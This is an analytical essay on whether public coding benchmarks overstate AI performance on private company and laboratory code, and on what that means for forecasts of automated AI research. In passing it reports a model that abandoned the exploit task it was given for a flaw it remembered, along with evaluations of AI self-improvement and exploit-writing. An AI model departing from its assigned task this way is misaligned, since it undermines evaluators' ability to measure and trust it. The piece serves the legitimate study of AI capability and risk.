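These results are now out of date. METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part, and others had held back tasks, because they did not want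 to work without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, a problem that gets worse as the tools improve.

### A company that ordered twice the output

Field data avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and by the end AI wrote about 90% of them. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, presumably because more people were also submitting them.

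Reviewers could not keep up, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated AI review covered much of the gap, growing from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

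He and colleagues checked whether much lighter scrutiny let more bad code through by looking at reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and the share for individual developers did not rise as they adopted AI.

The company did better than the SWE-Bench Pro and METR results would suggest, with more than a few usable changes and no wave of reverts. Its code was private, so models had probably not trained on it. In 2025, the best models resolved under 20% of SWE-Bench Pro's commercial tasks, and METR's maintainers would have rejected most of the changes that passed the tests.

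Even so, the results do not show that the benchmarks underrated the models. A benchmark score includes every failed attempt, but a developer can discard a failure, try again or repair the code before anyone else sees it. The number of pull requests leaves out those failures and the human work that went into the successes. Developers told to double their output can also raise that number by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

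A stable revert share is reassuring about serious, obvious faults, but the number of reverts still almost tripled along with the number of pull requests. Developers usually revert a change only if it causes trouble soon after merging and is easier to remove than to fix. They would seldom revert one for duplicating a function or lacking documentation, although such faults can slow later work.

Reviewers did find more to discuss in AI-written code. After the order to double output, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from 278,790 review conversations, with 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code. The extra review could reflect lower quality, larger changes or more cautious reviewers.

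Other projects merge a lot of code without any such discussion. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in review rates across 2,135 repositories for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with one. The difference disappeared after the researchers reweighted the data by contributor, which suggests that it depended more on who submitted the code than on whether AI had helped. An acceptance rate in everyday use is a much weaker measure of quality than METR's, because often nobody recorded a decision about the code.

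The company is also a single, unusual case. Managers who order a doubling of output probably already believe that their code, tests and staff suit AI. A firm with an old codebase and few tests might get much less from the same models, and would be less likely to attempt such an increase.

### More code and fewer extra releases

A merged change is useful only if it reaches users and they want it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

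One explanation is that much of the extra code is poor or unnecessary. But releases would lag behind coding even if every line were good, because a release also needs people to decide what to build, review it, test it and fix what breaks. If AI speeds up only the coding, then:

growth in releases = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

Here *c* is the share of the work on a release that goes into coding, and *s* is how many times faster the coding becomes. A rise of 180% makes *s* equal to 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases grow by 30%. That share is plausible, so the slow growth in releases is weak evidence of whether models solve coding tasks as well as their benchmark scores suggest.

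Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. Many projects publish on a fixed schedule, so extra work may go into larger releases instead of more frequent ones. Downloads depend on demand, which may not grow just because software becomes easier to write. Since 180% is the top of a range, the typical difference between activity and releases may be smaller than these two figures suggest.

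## Tests on AI laboratories' own code

If AI systems take over AI research, they will do much of the work in the laboratories' own repositories, which hold the code that trains, tests and runs the models. Results on that code are therefore more useful to forecasters than results on a startup's billing service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published such results. Models have improved quickly on well-defined internal tasks, but a laboratory can train its models on its own code and build its tools around those models, so success on that code is weak evidence of how a model will perform on code it has never seen.

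### OpenAI's pull requests and research bugs

In OpenAI's longest-running test of this kind, OpenAI PRs, models try to reproduce code changes made by the company's employees. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes the method. The agent starts with a company repository as it stood just before a pull request and a human-written description of the change. It edits the code using Python and a command line, and succeeds if the result passes hidden tests, which are also written by people. The format is close to SWE-bench's, but uses private code instead of open-source projects such as Django.

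In that system card, o3 passed 44% of the tasks and o4-mini 39%. At launch, OpenAI reported scores of 69.1% and 68.1% for the same models on SWE-bench Verified, so both scored at least 25 points lower on OpenAI's own code. As with SWE-Bench Pro, nobody matched the two sets of tasks, so the difference cannot be attributed to exposure alone.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, published in December 2025, still included the pull-request test among its self-improvement evaluations. By September 2026, OpenAI had moved to a different set. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one older test, Monorepo-Bench, was close to saturation, with models scoring too high for it to show further progress. It does not explain how Monorepo-Bench relates to the pull-request test, so results from the two cannot be combined into a single trend.

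OpenAI also dropped a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA). The GPT-5 system card described it as 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 solved about 2% of them. OpenAI later found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, so the score understated the models' ability. It was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed that models were far from doing a researcher's job.

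The closest replacement is a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers between several hours and several days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. OpenAI reports a meaningful improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but places Astra below the level that would indicate "High" capability for self-improvement under its safety framework.

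OpenAI chose debugging because it expects models to become good at it early. A bug can waste a great deal of computing time, and finding one mostly means searching through code and experiment records, which agents do well. But an agent asked to find a bug has been told that one exists, while a researcher with a disappointing result has to work out whether the code or the idea is wrong. Six of the test's tasks are closer to the researcher's situation, because the model gets no hint about what to look for. It has to rediscover misbehaviour or a flawed training environment that OpenAI found in real experiments.

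In another test, KernelGen 1P, agents write kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy calculations on a chip, for hardware that OpenAI designed. Public training data should contain little about that hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra performs strongly, but OpenAI also gives the agent reference materials, a development environment and tests of correctness and speed. The result is good evidence that a model can work with unfamiliar hardware when it has proper documentation. Exact documentation similarly helped small models with unfamiliar libraries.

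The rest of the suite uses public material. In one task, the agent must use a single GPU to cut the time needed to train a small language model. The best human solution cuts it by 72.38%, making training about 3.6 times faster. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI cautions that success on such a small set-up does not show that an agent can design and run the training of a leading model.

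### Private and public gains for the same models

A natural way to check public benchmarks is to compare a new model's improvement on them with its improvement on private tests. This is difficult for the newest models because many public scores are already close to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, so its successor had little room to improve. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

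Scores on private tests still had room to rise, and the gains were large. The first two rows below cover security work and come from OpenAI's system card. The third is Specific Labs' benchmark of licensed company code.

| Test | Material | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 262 compiled files from 19 privately developed programs | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, nearly all using undisclosed flaws | 4.5% | 45.5% |
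| Real-SWE | 10 tasks from company codebases | 16.2% | 33.8% |

Astra's large gains over Sol in three different kinds of work are hard to explain by exposure to public tests, even though all three samples are small once related tasks are counted together and none comes from the repositories where OpenAI does its research. If the progress had come mainly from memorizing public tests, the gains here should have been small.

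OpenAI's card also reports results on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model must turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting, but OpenAI thinks memory of old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from the following year, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement between the models was real even if the 100% score was too high.

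Good results on debugging and engineering do not necessarily extend to research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The result is early and covers only one method, and a fair comparison is difficult because the human researchers were free to pick a problem on which they succeeded. Still, it suggests that finding a new idea is a very different task from fixing a known fault, even when the code is equally unfamiliar.

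### Anthropic's evaluations run out

Anthropic first used self-contained research tasks that it had not released. In one, an agent has to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Anthropic treated a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to several hours of expert work. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model achieved a 34-fold speed-up. After that result, the test can no longer show how close a model is to replacing a researcher. It also never measured work in Anthropic's own codebase, since the agent started from a small program with one clear goal.

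Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this. METR noted that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become saturated by then, so the company had relied more on its staff's opinions of the models. METR (2026) found faults in the staff survey, including a missing answer that Anthropic had miscounted.

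By August, Anthropic was relying largely on evidence from everyday work. According to that month's risk report, as summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases. Anthropic believed AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

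Code output has risen far more than research speed. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Research speed rose less than twofold. Studies of ordinary firms have found the same pattern, with a smaller gap. The amount of AI-written code is therefore a very misleading measure of how close research is to automation.

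The public statement about speed was also firmer than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the confidential version of the August report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up, with the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one of Anthropic's own indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

METR could see that version because its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Its main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had grown 1.9 times as fast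 since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that share was.

Even the best evidence of faster research from inside the laboratories depends on benchmarks, so it raises the same question of validity. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, in which case the later rise looks too steep and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is too low. An index of this kind infers a benchmark's difficulty from which models do well on it, so heavy tuning by competitors could make a benchmark look easy and reduce the credit Claude gets for solving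 it.

Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks and more slowly on the vague, many-sided work that makes up the rest of a researcher's week.

METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

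### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

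That 88% is hard to interpret because it counts changes and doesn't measure how much of the thinking the models did. It would presumably include both a change in which a person corrected one line and a change that a person designed entirely and had an agent type. The remaining changes, about one in eight, went through without such help, and they could be important work or routine updates.

The finding on speed came from a different measure, an internal index of model capability that had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organization. Meanwhile, The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that AI's share of new code across Google had risen from 25% in October 2024 to 75%. If that share were a good guide to the speed of research, DeepMind's index should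 have risen faster as the share tripled.

In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He made the remark in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

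The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Progress might have slowed without AI as the easier improvements ran out, so AI could be a major factor even if the trend stayed steady. The pace of research may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, although such a change would be hard to detect so quickly.

The two accounts also had different purposes. The October finding was part of a formal assessment of whether a model was safe to release, and a large speed-up would have counted against release. A chief executive, by contrast, has reason to present the laboratory as moving fast. The October account deserves more weight because it rests on a stated measure. But Google's explanation for Argon's above-trend score depends on separating the effects of extra computing power and AI assistance, and outsiders cannot check how Google did that.

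### Whether a laboratory's own code is unseen

The code in all these tests is private only in the sense that outsiders have not seen it. The laboratory that owns the code also trains the model, so it could make the code partly or fully familiar to the model.

The most direct way for a model to have seen a laboratory's own code is through training. Google has trained at least one model on its internal code, which it used in its bug-reproduction study. This shows that such training is practical, but the Gemini models in DeepMind's assessment may not have had it. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions only "diverse datasets". Its description of the training data for o3 and o4-mini was slightly fuller and included information that its "researchers provide or generate". That phrase could cover internal code or exercises written for training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes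 the passage and gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

A laboratory has good reason not to train its public models on its own code. Models can reproduce their training data, as they did with Django's fixes, so a competitor could try to extract valuable methods through well-chosen prompts. A laboratory could avoid that risk by training a separate version on that code for its own staff. Scores for the public model would then understate how well AI works inside the company.

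Access at the time of use is simpler and probably more common. For its August risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 its internal Slack channels, documents and codebase, and asked it to review the report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An agent with that access could look up why a colleague made a decision, the kind of information missing from vague tickets at Meta and Alibaba. Other firms could give an agent similar access, but few have the model's developers on hand to adapt its tools when something goes wrong.

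A codebase can also be familiar to a model because earlier versions of the model wrote it. If Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, a new version of Claude works in a repository full of names and structures that earlier versions generated. It may perform better on that code than on code that people wrote in a different style. No published experiment separates this effect from the others, but it would grow with the share of AI-written code, even if the laboratory never trained on its own code.

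For all these reasons, the penalty for unfamiliar code is probably smaller inside a laboratory than at an outside firm using the same model. The size of the difference is unknown. A laboratory could estimate it by running its own model and a competitor's in two places, its own repositories and those of an unrelated company:

home advantage = (own model − rival model, at home) − (own model − rival model, elsewhere)

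Suppose a laboratory's model scores 75% on the laboratory's own code and a rival scores 65%, while on the other company's code they score 50% and 55%. The laboratory's model leads by 10 points on its own code and trails by 5 on the other company's, so its home advantage is 15 points. Comparing the models on the same tasks removes the effect of task difficulty, and subtracting one gap from the other removes any general difference in ability. Giving both models the same documents and scaffold would show how much of the 15 points came from training. Google is well placed to try this because some DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder.

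Outsiders cannot run such a test or check the results that laboratories publish. OpenAI has not released its 41 research bugs, so nobody else can look for the kind of broken tasks that spoiled OPQA. Outsiders also cannot determine whether Astra's training data included the fixes for those bugs or the discussions that led to them. The bugs are from the company's past, and the people who fixed them presumably wrote about them at the time.

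Outside assessors with inside access can answer some of these questions, but they may be unable to show their reasons. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a list of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. As Lorica notes, METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so some of the evidence was unavailable even to the assessors.

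## What the gap implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters extrapolate trends in what models can do, so the gap between public and private scores can mislead them. If models always do somewhat worse on unseen code, they reach any given level a little later than public scores suggest. If the gap is growing, public scores are also rising faster than ability, and the error grows the further forecasters extrapolate. Assuming a constant gap, the scores on SWE-Bench Pro imply a delay of about three months, though it could be a year because the run conditions changed. Even a year is small compared with the disagreement between leading forecasters, who differ mostly over things that coding tests don't measure.

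### Extrapolating time horizons

A resolve rate is awkward to extrapolate because it stops at 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt most of the tasks under much the same conditions as the agents, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

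chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take humans about 1.2 hours.

A forecaster chooses a horizon *H* at which AI could do the job in question, and works out how long the trend will take to get there:

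waiting time = doubling time × log₂(H / h)

Going from a 12-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 7.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The increase would take 2.6 years at the first rate and 1.8 years at the second. Reaching three working years would take another seven months at the slower rate and nearly five at the faster.

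The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this method to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts that the group had called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

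By August, the group was looking for alternatives to extrapolating time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the time horizon will start doubling faster.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at leading AI companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and project the excess. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it today, and the excess doubles every six months, they would work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in 18 months. This method doesn't rely on benchmark scores, but it requires accurate estimates of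 uplift, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### Saturating a benchmark, then adding time

The timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also used a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts by forecasting when AI will match the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. It then adds time for each ability that a superhuman coder would need and that RE-Bench does not test. These include handling much larger codebases, working without ready-made feedback, running several projects at once and mastering skills specific to leading laboratories. In simplified form:

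arrival = date of saturation + (total time for the gaps / average research speed-up)

Gaps that would take 24 months to close at the old pace of research would take 16 months if AI made research 1.5 times as fast on average.

If models have been exposed to RE-Bench, they could saturate it sooner, which would make this forecast too early. But adding a further delay for unseen company code may count the same problem twice, because the allowances for large codebases and specialized skills already cover part of it. Those allowances were mostly based on judgement, and tests on private code could improve them by showing how much later models reach the same score on unfamiliar code.

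### How much of METR's test is public

Most of METR's tasks are private. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) lists public material for 34 of the 228 tasks, or about 15%. These are all five RE-Bench tasks, 28 of the 157 tasks in the HCAST set, and one of the 66 very short tasks.

When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5–10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Its estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

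Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task, training a small chat model, that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The RE-Bench tasks involve writing the fastest or best-performing program, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work in general. METR therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate. Whatever its cause, a 40% shorter horizon equals 0.74 doublings, or about three months at the 131-day rate.

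METR's horizons are therefore much better protected than SWE-bench Verified against memorized answers, and the drops measured on disguised Django code do not apply to them. Their weakness as a guide to company code is that the tasks are self-contained and the people METR times are new to them, like a recent hire or a freelancer. An engineer who knows the codebase would finish equivalent work sooner. If that engineer needed a third of the time, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to only four hours of the engineer's work. With horizons doubling every 131 days, models would need about seven months to make up the difference.

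METR's estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. At the start of 2026, its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR updated its tests in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks added to the suite, and a continued exponential rise in some abilities.

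### Level and trend

An inflated score affects a forecast very differently depending on whether the inflation is constant or growing. Suppose one model has a measured horizon of 1 hour and another, released 524 days later, has one of 16 hours, which is four doublings at 131 days each. The table shows how long a forecaster should expect to wait for a horizon of 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work) under three assumptions about those measurements.

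| | Both accurate | Both inflated | Only the second inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon of the first model | 1 hour | 0.6 hours | 1 hour |
| True horizon of the second model | 16 hours | 9.6 hours | 9.6 hours |
| True doubling time | 131 days | 131 days | 161 days |
| Wait for 1,000 hours | 782 days | 878 days | 1,076 days |
| Extra delay | – | 3 months | 10 months |

The second model's true horizon is the same in the last two columns, but the delay is three times as long in the final column. This is because the growing inflation also made the trend look too steep, and the forecaster projected that error over almost seven doublings.

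METR's private-only results show no steady growth in inflation across models. But Opus 4.6 was the latest model in that comparison, and the last point on a trend strongly influences its slope.

Uncertainty about the human completion times mostly affects the level of the time horizons rather than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, which would bias the trend.

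The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although none of the models had changed.

Equal doublings may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so a trend that begins with it includes some easy doublings. However, growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12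 hours a year later, a doubling every three to four months.

### Turning a score gap into months

SWE-Bench Pro makes it possible to estimate how far company code lags behind public code in time. The best score on its commercial set rose from 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to 51.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 in mid-2026. That is 33.7 points in about 11 months, or 3.06 points a month. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 10 points higher on the public set, so:

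delay = gap / monthly gain = 10.0 / 3.06 ≈ 3.3 months

The margin of error on the gap was 6.3 points, so the delay could be between about one and five months, even if the figure for the monthly gain is exact.

Points are a poor unit for a long extrapolation, because three points a month would eventually take a score past 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here *p* is the resolve rate. The commercial score rose from −1.53 to 0.06 in log-odds, a gain of 0.145 a month. Muse Spark 1.1's public score is 0.47, so the gap is 0.41, a delay of 2.8 months at that rate. The two methods agree because these scores are near the middle of the range. For a model that scores 90% on public code and 80% on commercial code, the points method would give a delay of 3.3 months, but log-odds would give 5.6.

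Both calculations have the same serious flaw. Opus 4.1 ran with a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while Muse Spark 1.1 ran in a newer scaffold and probably had looser limits. These differences may account for some of the 33.7-point rise. If so, models improved more slowly than 3 points a month, and a 10-point gap represents a longer delay than calculated. The table shows how the results change with the score assumed for Opus 4.1 under the 2026 conditions.

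| Opus 4.1's commercial score under 2026 conditions | Points gained per month | Delay, from points | Delay, from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% (no change) | 3.1 | 3.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 30% (assumed) | 2.0 | 5.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 43% (assumed) | 0.8 | 13 months | 13 months |

The last row shows the result if looser limits had raised Opus 4.1's odds of success by the same factor as they raised Claude Sonnet 4's on the public set. Scale could replace these assumptions with a measurement by rerunning Opus 4.1, or any other 2025 model that is still available, on the commercial set.

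A forecaster also needs to take the gap and the rate of progress from comparable runs. OpenAI notes that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or 7.1 points a month. Dividing the 10-point gap by that rate would cut the estimated delay to six weeks. But the rise compares Scale's early runs with later scores from developers' own set-ups, and faulty tests and copied fixes affected the public set.

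The same scores give a rough check on whether the gap is growing. Between Opus 4.1 and Muse Spark 1.1, the log-odds rose by 1.69 on the public set and 1.59 on the commercial set. Each model's two runs seem to have had similar conditions, so changes in set-up should largely cancel out. The public rise was larger by 0.10, with a margin of error of 0.44, so the public trend could be accurate, or exposure could account for up to about a third of it. Two models are too few to settle the matter, but they give no good reason to expect the ten-month kind of error more than the three-month kind.

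### From startup tickets to AI research

These delays apply to bug fixes and new features at startups. Some AI research consists of similar tasks. Someone has to repair the program that prepares training data, add an option to an evaluation script or find out why an experiment crashed, and a test or a rerun soon shows whether the change worked. Other parts of research don't start from a defined task. A researcher has to decide which of twenty ideas deserves a week of scarce computing time, whether a small improvement is real, and when to give up.

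OpenAI's figures suggest that a task's resemblance to a ticket is only a rough guide to whether agents can do it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which are not much like tickets, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference work resembles ordinary engineering, but it can be very hard because a small change may affect speed, memory and accuracy at once. Scores on startup code could therefore overstate what models can do in a laboratory, even on pure programming tasks.

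The figures also qualify OpenAI's earlier claim, in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can sometimes finish tasks of that length and still fail at more than half of those that would take a few hours. Such an agent would be useful, but someone would have to check every result.

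Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's tasks are far too aggressive. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so correcting for it would push a forecast back by 15 to 22 months at METR's two doubling rates. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, which would push the forecasts back further.

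The 80% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because it depends heavily on failures at short tasks. METR found that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would almost double if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. In a real company, agents may fail short tasks because a request is unclear or, as critics have suggested to Naam, impossible. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests an internal 50% horizon of around two hours. That is well below METR's estimates for leading models, but the gap is much smaller than a factor of 33. The shortfall is still larger than SWE-Bench Pro's public-private gap implies, which suggests that messy work causes more of the problem than unseen code.

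METR has found weaknesses in judgement too. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, and no resolve rate on public or private code would have predicted that result.

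### Where forecasters disagree

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

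The group's main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of reaching that level by November had been less than 4%. The group then tried several ways of projecting the trend.

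| What the method projects | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing and judging experiments ("research taste") | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift to staff | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

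The full model gives a later date if it must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. No row uses a resolve rate, so correcting SWE-bench scores for exposure would have little direct effect on the forecast.

The best reply to the group is that most of these methods rely on the same sources, either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic and its staff, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate also depends on an index of benchmark scores. According to 凤凰网's news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR got speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 when it varied its assumptions about how hard the benchmarks were. Using 1.1 instead of 1.9 lowers the AI-driven speed-up from 1.7 to about 1.1, which removes most of the reason for the new forecast.

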